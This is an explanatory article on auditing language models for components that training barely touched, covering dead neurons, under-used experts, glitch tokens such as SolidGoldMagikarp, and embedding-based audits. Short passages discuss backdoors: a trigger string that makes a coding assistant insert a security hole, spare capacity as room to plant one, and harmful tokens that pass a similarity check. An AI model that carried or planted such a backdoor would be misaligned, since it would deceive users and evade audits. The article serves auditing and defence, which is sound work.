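# Auditing neural networks for components that training barely touched

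## What it means for training to miss part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them, many thousands of times over. A large language model, which is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of weights, and training does not adjust them all equally. Some weights in the finished model have changed at nearly every step of training, while others have hardly changed at all.

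A component is any separable part of a network, from a single weight up to a whole layer. Components that training barely touched raise two worries. The simpler one is that they can make the model behave erratically. Their values are often still close to the random ones they started with, and an input that uses them can make the model produce nonsense. A well-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a token (one of the text fragments in a model's fixed vocabulary) that hardly occurred in some models' training text.

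The other worry is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs unless the prompt contains a certain string, in which case it adds a security hole. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Some researchers argue that spare capacity makes backdoors easier to plant, because an attacker can put them in parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle, without harming the model's normal performance.

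### How a network learns

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a loss function turns the mismatch between its outputs and the right answers into a single number, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. In the simplest method, gradient descent, every weight takes a small step against its own slope. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, write the step for a weight $w$ as

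$$w(t+1) = w(t) - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a slope of 2, the weight falls by 0.2. With a slope of 0 it stays exactly where it was.

The whole training set is too large to process at every step, so each step uses a small random batch. A weight that matters only for rare examples therefore has a slope of zero in most steps.

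The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that language models commonly use Adam or its variant AdamW because gradients vary so much in size between weights. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. As a result, a weight whose gradients are always small moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

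Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the form that Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a textbook chapter, derives for plain gradient descent, the step becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. The shrinking goes on whether or not the examples have anything to teach that weight. Take a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1: each step multiplies the weight by 0.9999. If no gradient pushes back, 37% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

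### Why the gradient misses some parts

The slope for a weight is a product of factors along the path from that weight to the loss. If any factor is zero, so is the slope.

The simplest way for a parameter to get zero gradient is for the input that uses it never to occur. A language model looks up each incoming token in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per token. When a token is absent from a batch, its row takes no part in the computation. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that if the token never occurs, only weight decay can change its row, which then drifts towards zero. Without decay, the row stays at its starting value. The model's output table also has one row per token, but it scores the candidates for the next token, and every training step updates every row. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, explain that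 the loss pulls the correct token's row towards the model's current internal state and pushes every other row away. In a model with separate input and output tables, a token that never occurs in the training text can therefore have an input row that gets no gradient and an output row that has moved at every step.

A neuron can also block its own gradient. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron has a single weight of −1 and its inputs are always positive. The sum is always negative, so the output is always 0. A tiny change in the weight leaves the output at 0, so the slope is 0 too. Google's guide for developers warns that such a neuron can get stuck because it has no gradient to change its weights. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*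 (2021), a survey, reports that these "dead" ReLU neurons are common at individual steps of training but rarely stay dead for the entire run. A different batch, or a change in the layers below, can make the sum positive again.

In mixture-of-experts models, training can miss much more than one neuron. These models contain layers made of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which every expert contributes in proportion to its routing probability, so an expert's gradient is that probability times the error. If one expert has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, the first gets 900 times the gradient, improves faster, and so tends to look like the better choice next time. The low-probability expert can recover, but slowly.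 With two experts and a steady signal in its favour, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting probability, so an expert starting at 0.001 needs roughly ten times as long as one starting at 0.01. When the router skips all but a few experts, some often get no gradient at all, according to *Robust Experts* (2025). Developers counter this by penalising unbalanced routing.

Finally, the optimiser can shrink an update after the gradient has arrived. Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, can leave some neurons with persistently small updates.

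### Two measures of the training signal

"Under-trained" is a comparison: it means that a component received far less training signal than comparable components did. "Untrained" is the extreme case of none. To compare, one needs a quantity, and there are two natural candidates. Write $g_c(t)$ for the gradient of all the weights in component $c$ at step $t$, and $w_c(t)$ for the weights themselves. Over a run of $T$ steps, the total gradient and the net movement are

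$$S_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g_c(t) \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad M_c = \lVert w_c(T) - w_c(0) \rVert$$

The total gradient is the sum of the gradient magnitudes from the training examples. The net movement is the distance between the weights' initial and final values. Both tend to grow with the number of weights in the component, so it makes sense to compare one embedding row with another, or one neuron with others in its layer, but not a neuron with a whole layer.

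A component can have a nonzero total gradient but no net movement. Suppose it is a single weight that starts at 0 and is trained for two steps with a learning rate of 1. If the gradients are −1 and +1, the updates are +1 and −1, and the weight ends back at 0. Its net movement is 0, but its total gradient, summed as absolute values, is 2. Anyone who compared only the first and last weights would conclude that training had never touched it.

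Weight decay causes the opposite mistake. The input row of an absent token has a total gradient of 0, but decay may shrink the row almost to zero, which counts as movement. Adam also weakens the link between movement and total gradient. It moves a weight with a steady gradient of 1 about as far as a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001, although their total gradients differ by a factor of a million.

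It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Danovski and colleagues compared each weight's net displacement, relative to its starting size, with the total distance it had moved, including reversals. The two rose together, and no weight had moved far and ended up near its starting point. But their network had 83 parameters and learned to classify iris flowers. It used all the training examples at every step, which avoids batch noise, and it used neither weight decay nor Adam. Those three factors are most of what would make the measures diverge in a language model, so the result is at best weak evidence that the measures would agree there.

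### Four conditions that look alike

A component that does little on ordinary inputs, or has almost no gradient when someone examines it, is not necessarily under-trained, because three other conditions can produce the same signs.

In one genuine case of under-training, a model's vocabulary contains a token for a forgotten username that never appears in the training text. The token's row in the input embedding matrix is therefore untrained.

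A redundant component has learned something, but the model can do without it. If two neurons respond to closing brackets in exactly the same way, for example, you can delete one and double the outgoing weights of the other without changing the model's outputs. The same seems to be true of much larger parts. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) cites work by Gromov and colleagues in which up to half of the layers in some language models proved dispensable. Removing a layer can show that the model can spare it, but not whether the layer ever learned anything. Which layer looks most expendable also depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The first measured how similar the layers' internal representations are. Layer 7 came out as most expendable, and removing it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by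 9.6%. The second swapped the positions of two layers and measured the effect on the output. Layer 17 came out as most expendable, and removing it raised perplexity by only 2.5%. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a related finding by Kim and colleagues that the pattern of redundancy in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used for calibration.

A specialised component is one that learned from rare inputs, such as a neuron that responds to chess notation. On a thousand news articles, this neuron would be inactive and have almost no gradient. But during training it had strong gradients whenever a chess game came up, and the model would play chess worse without it.

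A converged component has finished learning. Suppose a network with one weight is learning to output 2 when given 1, with half the squared error as its loss, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. The weight goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and after ten steps the gradient has shrunk from 2 to about 0.002 in size. The gradient is almost zero even though the network depends entirely on this weight. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the language model LLaMA-7B, which was fine-tuned on the same unfamiliar book texts for eight passes. The updates shrank from pass to pass at all three learning rates tested.

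| Condition | Gradient during training | Gradient on ordinary text at the end | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | Little or none | Usually little | Usually small |
| Redundant | Substantial | Varies | Small, since other parts do the same work |
| Specialised | Strong, on rare inputs | Near zero | Small on ordinary text, harmful on the rare inputs |
| Converged | Strong early on | Near zero | Often large |

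A working backdoor counts as a specialised component. Whoever planted it had to train or edit some weights to respond to the trigger, so those weights are no longer untouched, even if they were before. Someone who searches for backdoors among under-trained components is assuming that the attacker chose such components and that signs of under-training survived the attack.

### Three kinds of evidence, and who can get them

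Anyone who can download a model can compute weight statistics, such as the length of an embedding row or the angle between two rows, from the finished weights without any data. But different histories can lead to the same number. If a row is short, decay may have shrunk it without it ever having a gradient, or training may have made it short for a reason.

Activation frequency is how often, or how strongly, a component is active on a chosen set of inputs. Measuring it requires running those inputs and reading the model's internal values. A customer using a chat window sees only the model's outputs, so in practice this measurement too requires the weights, along with suitable text. The choice of text can change the result. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) counts a neuron as inactive only if it outputs zero on the entire training set. Outsiders can seldom apply this test, because developers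 frequently release models without their training data, as *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) notes. They have to use public text instead, and the chess neuron will look dead if that text contains no chess.

An auditor with the weights and some text can also compute fresh gradients, but these describe the finished model and give little evidence of what happened earlier in training. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) searched open models for dead neurons this way in *Aurora*. They acknowledge that examining a model after training makes it harder to tell a dead neuron from one that represents a stable feature.

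That leaves gradient history, meaning any record made during the training run: logged gradients, the optimiser's internal state, or checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Only the developer can make these records, but some research groups publish their checkpoints. Those of the Pythia language models cover step 0 and then every thousandth step up to 143,000, according to *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), so anyone can calculate the net movement of any component in them. Checkpoints aren't enough to calculate the total gradient, because they miss changes that cancel out between saves, such as a weight going up by 1 and then down by 1.

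Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025) built *Pico*, a framework for training small language models, partly to fill this gap. It saves gradients and activations at set intervals, along with the batch of text that produced them. These are still samples from the run, and the group warns that saving them frequently can require considerably more storage and computation.

Adam's internal state comes closer to a complete record, since it already contains a running average of every weight's squared gradient. Li and colleagues found this average a good substitute for a standard measure of how sensitive a model is to each weight. But older gradients count for less in the average. At the usual setting of 0.999, a gradient from 1,000 steps ago counts for 37% as much as a new one, and a gradient from 10,000 steps ago for less than 0.01%. The average therefore covers only the last stretch of training,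 and an auditor can't use it to tell whether a component learned anything earlier.

A full log would settle the question, but for a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per gradient, logging 143,000 steps would take about 286 terabytes. Storing only the total gradient would take far less space because it requires just one running sum per component. A developer could update these sums at each step and publish them with the model, if someone had chosen before training which components to track.

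## Finding untrained tokens from their embedding weights

An auditor can do without such records most easily when checking embedding rows. Each row belongs to one token, so the training signal it received depends mostly on how often that token occurred in the training text, and an auditor can predict from the update rules what happens to a row whose token never occurred. In 2024, a year after the problem of untrained tokens came to light by accident, Land and Bartolo of the AI company Cohere developed a method that uses these predictions to find such tokens.

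### How SolidGoldMagikarp was discovered

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were trying to generate prompts that would make a GPT model produce a chosen output. As they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they ran k-means clustering on the model's embedding rows, which sorts the rows into groups and gives each group a centre, the average of its members. To see what each group had in common, they looked up the token nearest to its centre, expecting something typical of the group. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up, among them SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and cloneembedreportprint, and these tokens seldom belonged to the group being examined.

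Many of the strange tokens had embedding rows among the closest to the average of all 50,257 rows. The researchers had first guessed that these tokens would have the shortest rows, the ones closest to zero, but that was wrong.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat the strings, it returned "distribute" for SolidGoldMagikarp and "182" for TheNitromeFan. An older model, GPT-3 davinci-instruct-beta, gave evasive replies, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. To compile a full list, they asked this older model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, which left a few thousand candidates. They then gave the candidates to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. Most of those were pieces of familiar words that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". They published the 141 tokens they considered truly strange.

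Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that these tokens had played very little part in training, but they had no good argument for why the tokens' embedding rows should cluster near the average. A reader offered one in a LessWrong comment on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. The reader argued that the rows end up near the average because they are also output rows, which get a gradient even when the token never occurs.

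### Why a vocabulary contains tokens that never occur in training

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build it before training the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. Nearly all tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes as its only tokens. The algorithm counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in the collection, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary has the planned size. The tokenizer later applies the same merges in the same order to new text.

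A string gets its own token if it is frequent in the text sample used to build the tokenizer. If the developers then train the model on other text, or filter the text more strictly, the token can stay in the vocabulary without appearing in the training text. This is probably what happened to SolidGoldMagikarp. Commenters in the LessWrong thread traced it and several other names to a leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. Some had posted more than 100,000 of these comments, which developers would have an obvious reason to filter out of training text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public corpus of nine billion tokens, which supports the general explanation.

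A single document can be enough to add useless tokens to a tokenizer's vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published their tokenizer's data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several of its useless tokens to their sources. One group of long tokens came from a document that repeated misspelled "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text to show how long Java variable names can be. Another group came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

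Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because the algorithm keeps every intermediate token. GPT-2's vocabulary contains Nitrome as token 42,066, TheNitrome as 42,089 and TheNitromeFan as 42,090. When the full username occurs, the tokenizer applies all the merges and outputs only TheNitromeFan. The TheNitrome token can appear only where that string is not followed by "Fan". Ordinary words leave fragments too. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) found "trieve" and "OOLEAN", left over from "retrieve" and "BOOLEAN", among the under-trained tokens of their own models.

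Deleting the fragments afterwards is difficult because longer words are built from them. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure". Without the merge that forms it, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens instead of one, and Qwen3.8-27B then fails on a word it used to handle. When the group deleted the merges behind all glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of those tokens became normal, but 10% of the normal ones broke, and the total number of failures rose.

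### The input side: rows that shrink

In a model with separate input and output tables, only weight decay can change the input row of an absent token. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the row's norm, or length, after $T$ steps is

$$\lVert w(T)\rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\lVert w(0)\rVert$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the factor is $0.99997^{100{,}000}$, so an untrained token's row shrinks to about 5% of its initial length. Gradient updates counteract this decay in the rows of common tokens. Land and Bartolo's first indicator is the row's length, or norm. An auditor sorts the input rows by length and starts with the shortest.

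In a training run the learning rate changes over time, so the power becomes a product over all steps. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked the formula on OLMoE, an open language model with a public training corpus. Based on the model's learning-rate schedule, weight decay alone should have shrunk a row by a factor of about $e^{26}$ to $e^{27}$. For a starting norm near 1, that gives a final norm between $2\times10^{-12}$ and $5\times10^{-12}$. The model has 251 rows close to zero, and 250 of them have norms between $3.2\times10^{-12}$ and $3.5\times10^{-12}$.

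None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the corpus, and every token that did occur had a norm of at least 0.11. The sample is less than a hundredth of a percent of the training data, so a token's absence from it is weak evidence that the token never occurred in training. The norms are better evidence, because Adam takes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate even when the gradient is tiny. A single occurrence late in training would have raised the norm of the token's row many orders of magnitude above $10^{-12}$. When the schedule is known, the norm can therefore separate tokens that almost certainly never occurred from tokens that were just rare.

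The same effect may explain why many tokens in Rumbelow and Watkins's post are almost equally far from the average row. They listed the 50 tokens closest to that average in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but has separate input and output embedding tables. The first 28, including SolidGoldMagikarp, all lie between 0.062 and 0.064 from the average. Rows that had decayed almost to zero would show this pattern, since each would be about as far from the average as zero is.

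### The output side: rows that drift together

The norm can't identify untrained tokens in a model with tied embeddings, because the output gradient keeps changing every row. Liu and colleagues searched 291 open model repositories for input embedding rows with a norm below $10^{-6}$, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embeddings and in none of the 101 tied models. In GPT-2, which has tied embeddings, rare tokens often have rows with unusually large norms, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

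The direction of an output row is more informative than its length. Let $h$ be the model's internal vector just before it predicts the next token, and $w_i$ the output row of token $i$. The token's score is the dot product $w_i \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $y$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss is $-\ln p_y$ and its gradient for row $i$ is

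$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \bigl(p_i - [\,i=y\,]\bigr)\,h$$

where the bracket is 1 if token $i$ was the correct one and 0 otherwise. The factor is negative only for the correct token, so the row of an absent token only ever moves away from $h$. Under plain gradient descent without decay, its row ends up at

$$w_i(T) = w_i(0) - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i(t)\,h(t)$$

The vectors $h(t)$ are the same for every token, and only the probabilities differ. Absent tokens start with nearly equal probabilities because their rows are all small and random, so those rows receive almost the same total shift. For example, if two rows start at $(0.1,\ 0.3)$ and $(-0.2,\ 0.1)$ and both shift by $(-3,\ 0)$, the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.14 to 0.997, so they point in almost the same direction.

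The output row of a token absent from the training data still receives a gradient at every step, so it isn't strictly untrained. But none of those gradients distinguish its token from the other absent ones.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved a version of this for gradient descent with weight decay. If tokens $i$ and $j$ never occur, one step changes the distance between their output rows by at most the factor

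$$1 - \eta\lambda + \eta\, r^2 p$$

where $r$ is the largest possible length of $h$ and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any example. The rows approach each other whenever $r^2 p < \lambda$. In a model whose internal vector has 4,096 entries, normalised to an average size of about 1, $r^2$ is 4,096. With a decay of 0.1, the condition holds once $p$ is below 0.000024. Blind guessing among 100,000 tokens already gives each a probability of 0.00001, so the rows may start to converge early in training.

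The proof does not cover AdamW, so Lazić and colleagues tested it experimentally. They trained small models with 100 tokens held out of the data. The held-out tokens' rows became far more similar to one another than the other tokens' rows did, even without weight decay. They also found strongly correlated rows among the 99 tokens that Google's Gemma 3 models reserve for later use.

Land and Bartolo's second indicator uses this shared direction. The auditor picks a set $R$ of tokens that surely never occurred, averages their output rows, and measures the cosine distance of every other row from that average:

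$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} w_i \qquad\qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A distance of 0 means a token's row points in the same direction as the known unused rows, and 1 means it is at a right angle to that direction. This distance is the main indicator in tied models and a cross-check on the input norm in models with separate input and output tables.

### Checking the indicators on OLMo

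Both indicators are indirect, but they can be checked against the number of times each token occurred in the training data. Few developers publish enough data for this, but those of OLMo v1.7, an open language model with seven billion weights, do. Land and Bartolo compared the indicators with token counts from the first epoch of its training and found strong correlations across ten orders of magnitude in frequency, not just for absent tokens.

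Their other check tested whether the model could repeat the token. They used three prompts that make repetition very easy, such as a log of identical trials in which a device copies its input. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in each of the first three output positions on all three prompts. They normally run this test only on the 2% of tokens that the indicator ranks as most suspicious. For OLMo they also ran it on all the other tokens, which shows how much they miss by testing only the top 2%.

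The full run covered 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191. Among the 993 candidates with the shortest input rows, the test confirmed 175. Measured against the prompting test, that gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{175}{993} \approx 18\% \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{175}{191} \approx 92\%$$

A random 2% of the vocabulary would have contained about four of the 191 tokens, so the ranking is very good at narrowing the search. The precision looks poor mainly because the cut-off is fixed at 993 tokens. Even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 19%. There were no false positives at the very lowest norms. The choice of indicator made little difference, as four alternatives, all based on the output rows, gave between 177 and 179 confirmed tokens.

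These percentages measure how well the norm predicts that a model will fail to repeat a token, not how well it predicts under-training. Many of the 818 unconfirmed candidates may well have received very little training signal, because the prompts show the token repeatedly and a model can sometimes copy a string whose embedding it has hardly learned. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens pass the test and still cause errors elsewhere. A model can also fail on a token it has learned, since one with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Tang and colleagues used a broader behavioural test and got a very different result, with 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary failing at least one of the repeating, spelling and letter-counting tasks.

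### How much the count varies between models

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained in the models they examined. The share varies widely between models, as this selection from their results shows.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 / 999 | 0.10% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
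| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

The first four rows are the best evidence that tokens go untrained when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different data. GPT-NeoX used the same dataset for both and has only 10 confirmed untrained tokens. OLMo reuses that tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has 178. GPT-J likewise reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium. SolidGoldMagikarp is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

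Data mismatch doesn't fully explain the counts, because the two Gemma models share a vocabulary and their counts still differ by a factor of four. The largest counts are probably too low. Land and Bartolo tested only about 2% of each vocabulary. They checked this cut-off on OLMo, where most candidates passed, but in Qwen1.5 32B 83% of the candidates failed, so some tokens beyond the cut-off would probably fail too.

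The kinds of tokens that end up under-trained depend on what the developers put into the tokenizer. Chizhov and colleagues categorized the most suspicious 2% of tokens in three coding models, without confirming individually that each was under-trained. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% of these tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. In StarCoder2, which has a much smaller vocabulary, 44% were whole or partial names of variables and functions.

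Knowing how fragments arise can also help find under-trained tokens in closed models, whose weights outsiders can't read. Land and Bartolo picked long tokens that were part of still longer ones from a published tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2, and found that Claude 2.1 mishandled some of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer.

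### Where the indicators fail

How well the input norm identifies untrained tokens depends on how weight decay was applied to the embeddings, which developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so the rows of tokens absent from the training data never shrank, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead. The software behind Pythia and GPT-NeoX applies decay only to rows in use at that step, so an absent token's row keeps its starting length. The norm still worked fairly well in those models because the starting values were low compared with those of trained rows, but that may not be true of other models.

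This weakness could grow. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 2 exclude embeddings from weight decay because small embeddings can make training less stable. Excluding them also removes the clearest sign that a token was absent from the training data.

The output indicator works without weight decay but needs reference tokens chosen by hand. Good candidates are placeholder tokens reserved for later use, spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and the bytes F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Tokens such as the mask marker can be poor choices. Land and Bartolo expected them to be entirely untrained, but in many models they had evidently occurred in the training data, probably because programmers write about them in code and tutorials. If the reference set includes such tokens, its average points in a slightly wrong direction.

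Some tokens are under-trained only as inputs or only as outputs. For example, the token that marks the start of a text appears constantly in the input, but the model never has to predict it. Its row in the input embedding matrix is well trained, but its row in the output matrix resembles that of a token absent from the training data, and the model fails to repeat the token when asked. Whether an audit flags this token depends on which matrix the auditor checks.

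Both indicators are also designed for cases where nobody is trying to defeat them. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes tokens designed to cause harm that passed the similarity check in all 20 model pairs tested.

### Planting reference tokens before training

A developer can avoid guessing at references by adding a few dummy tokens to the vocabulary and keeping them out of the training data. After training, their rows show what an absent token's row looks like in that model. This adds only a few rows, which is much less overhead than logging gradients, but both methods have to be set up before training starts.

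Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) used the technique in *MUTANT* to judge their tokenizer for Indian languages. They trained two models of about a billion weights with tied embeddings, one with their tokenizer and one with plain byte-pair encoding. The vocabularies differed only in the last 10%, where their tokenizer learned multi-word phrases and the other kept merging pieces of words. The model with the phrases had far fewer tokens close to the dummy rows. This compares only weights, so it doesn't show how many of those nearby tokens actually misbehave.

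Chizhov and colleagues added the behavioural step. They planted three unused tokens in each of a series of small tied models trained on code, and ran the prompting test on the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. With plain byte-pair encoding, 640 failed. They then changed the tokenizer's merge rule to favour strings found in many repositories and programming languages over strings repeated many times in one project. With the best variant, only 44 failed. The real improvement may be larger, because the test covered only 646 tokens and so could not have counted many more than 640 failures.

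In a model with tied embeddings, the output gradient moves every row at every step, so the paper can't be right that the planted embeddings are unchanged during training. The comparison still works, and it depends on this movement, because the planted rows drift in the same direction as those of the other absent tokens.

### Searching by clusters, and newer audits

If absent tokens end up close together, an auditor can also look for clusters without any reference. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), introduced GlitchHunter, a tool that does this. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix and splits the resulting graph into tightly connected groups. It then samples 5% of each group and prompts the model to repeat those tokens, spell them and count their letters. It keeps the groups whose samples contain failures, builds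 a new graph from them, and repeats until the set of remaining tokens stops shrinking.

On eight open models, this took 41 to 124 minutes per model, compared with 237 to 644 minutes for testing every token. On average, 99% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, and it found 63% of all glitch tokens. Since it missed over a third, many glitch tokens seem to lie outside the clusters. Under-training is unlikely to explain all glitch tokens, because Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models share only about a third of theirs despite using the same tokenizer and training data.

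Audits from 2026 use only the weights, without running the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) breaks the output matrices of three open models down into their main directions and uses these to score each token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the score picked out a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported.

The much larger survey by Liu and colleagues found a kind of harm unrelated to strange replies. It affects gated sequence models such as Mamba, which carry earlier text in a running state instead of using attention to look back at it, as a standard transformer does. Of the 38 such models with separate tables, 20 had near-zero input rows for tokens that can occur in real text, including pieces of Telugu and Basque words and chat-format markers.

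Near-zero rows can produce very large gradients when someone trains one of these models further. Each layer first rescales its input to a standard size by dividing by its magnitude, with a small floor to avoid division by zero. For a near-zero row, the floor sets the divisor, and the gradient can grow up to a thousandfold in that layer. In a transformer, the first layer's attention normally mixes in vectors of ordinary size from earlier tokens, which stops the growth there. In a gated model, the current token controls how much of the stored context gets through. A near-zero token lets almost nothing through, so the signal stays tiny and the gradient keeps growing across layers, in some models by a total factor of more than $10^{30}$.

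Before each update, common training software adds up the squares of all gradients to check that the step isn't too large. A single gradient above about $1.8\times10^{19}$ makes this sum overflow to infinity. The software then divides every gradient by infinity, which makes them all zero, so the batch contributes nothing to training and no error message appears. When Liu and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu, this happened on about 20% of the steps. The near-zero embedding row also lost its own gradient, so it stayed near zero and caused the same failure the next time its token came up. Limiting the input embeddings' gradients separately from the rest, which takes three lines of code, let the affected rows recover in a single step.

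## When embedding weights and model behaviour disagree: gpt-oss and later models

Land and Bartolo's indicators are based on the idea that a token the model can't handle will have either a very short row in the input matrix or a row in the output matrix that points the same way as the rows of unused tokens. In gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, the shortest rows belong to tokens that probably never occurred in training. But many of the tokens that gpt-oss and its closed relatives mishandle have unusually long rows.

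### Short rows and long rows

Every OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 used the same tokenizer, with about 200,000 tokens. Outsiders can read the vocabulary, but only gpt-oss's embedding matrix is public. In September 2025 an independent researcher plotted the norms of the matrix's rows and found a separate group of about 936 rows with very small norms, around 2. These rows belong to reserved special tokens, unused bytes such as F5 to FF, and one odd five-byte string. The string's first two bytes and last three bytes each form a Chinese character, but in different encodings, so it may come from corrupted text.

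The researcher attributed the short rows to weight decay. That is possible, but the decay must have been much weaker than in OLMoE, where absent tokens ended up with norms around $10^{-12}$. Training may instead have left these rows at their initial values. A gpt-oss row has 2,880 entries, so a norm of 2 means a typical entry of about 0.04, which is an ordinary size for a random starting value.

The longest embedding rows belong to English tokens such as " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7). Another of these tokens, "ocode", probably comes from "pseudocode", which the tokenizer splits in two, though it looks like a glitch token. The researcher guessed that these tokens are either very common or typical of reasoning about code, which may have dominated the last stage of training.

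When tokens made of plain English characters are removed, the top of the list consists of Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites, with norms of about 195 to 214. These norms are a hundred times that of an unused row, although one would expect such phrases to be rare in filtered training text.

### Asking five models to translate the tokens

GPT-5 can't handle some of these tokens, but it doesn't treat them as blank. When the researcher asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people", so the token's embedding row probably contains some information about its meaning.

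The researcher then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked five models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. Claude 4, included as a control, always answered correctly. It has a different tokenizer, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate. The published results list 49 of the tokens:

| Model | Correct all four times | Never correct |
|---|---|---|
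| GPT-5 | 18 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 26 |

All five models failed every time on 11 tokens and succeeded every time on two. As with OpenAI's older models, the weights of an open model helped find glitch tokens in closed ones. But the test doesn't show that large embedding norms predict failure, because it included no Chinese tokens with ordinary norms for comparison.

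The tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. GitHub contains spam repositories and lists of phrases for content filters to block, so these tokens may have entered the models' training data from there. The researcher acknowledged that a phrase with many GitHub hits may just be common across the internet.

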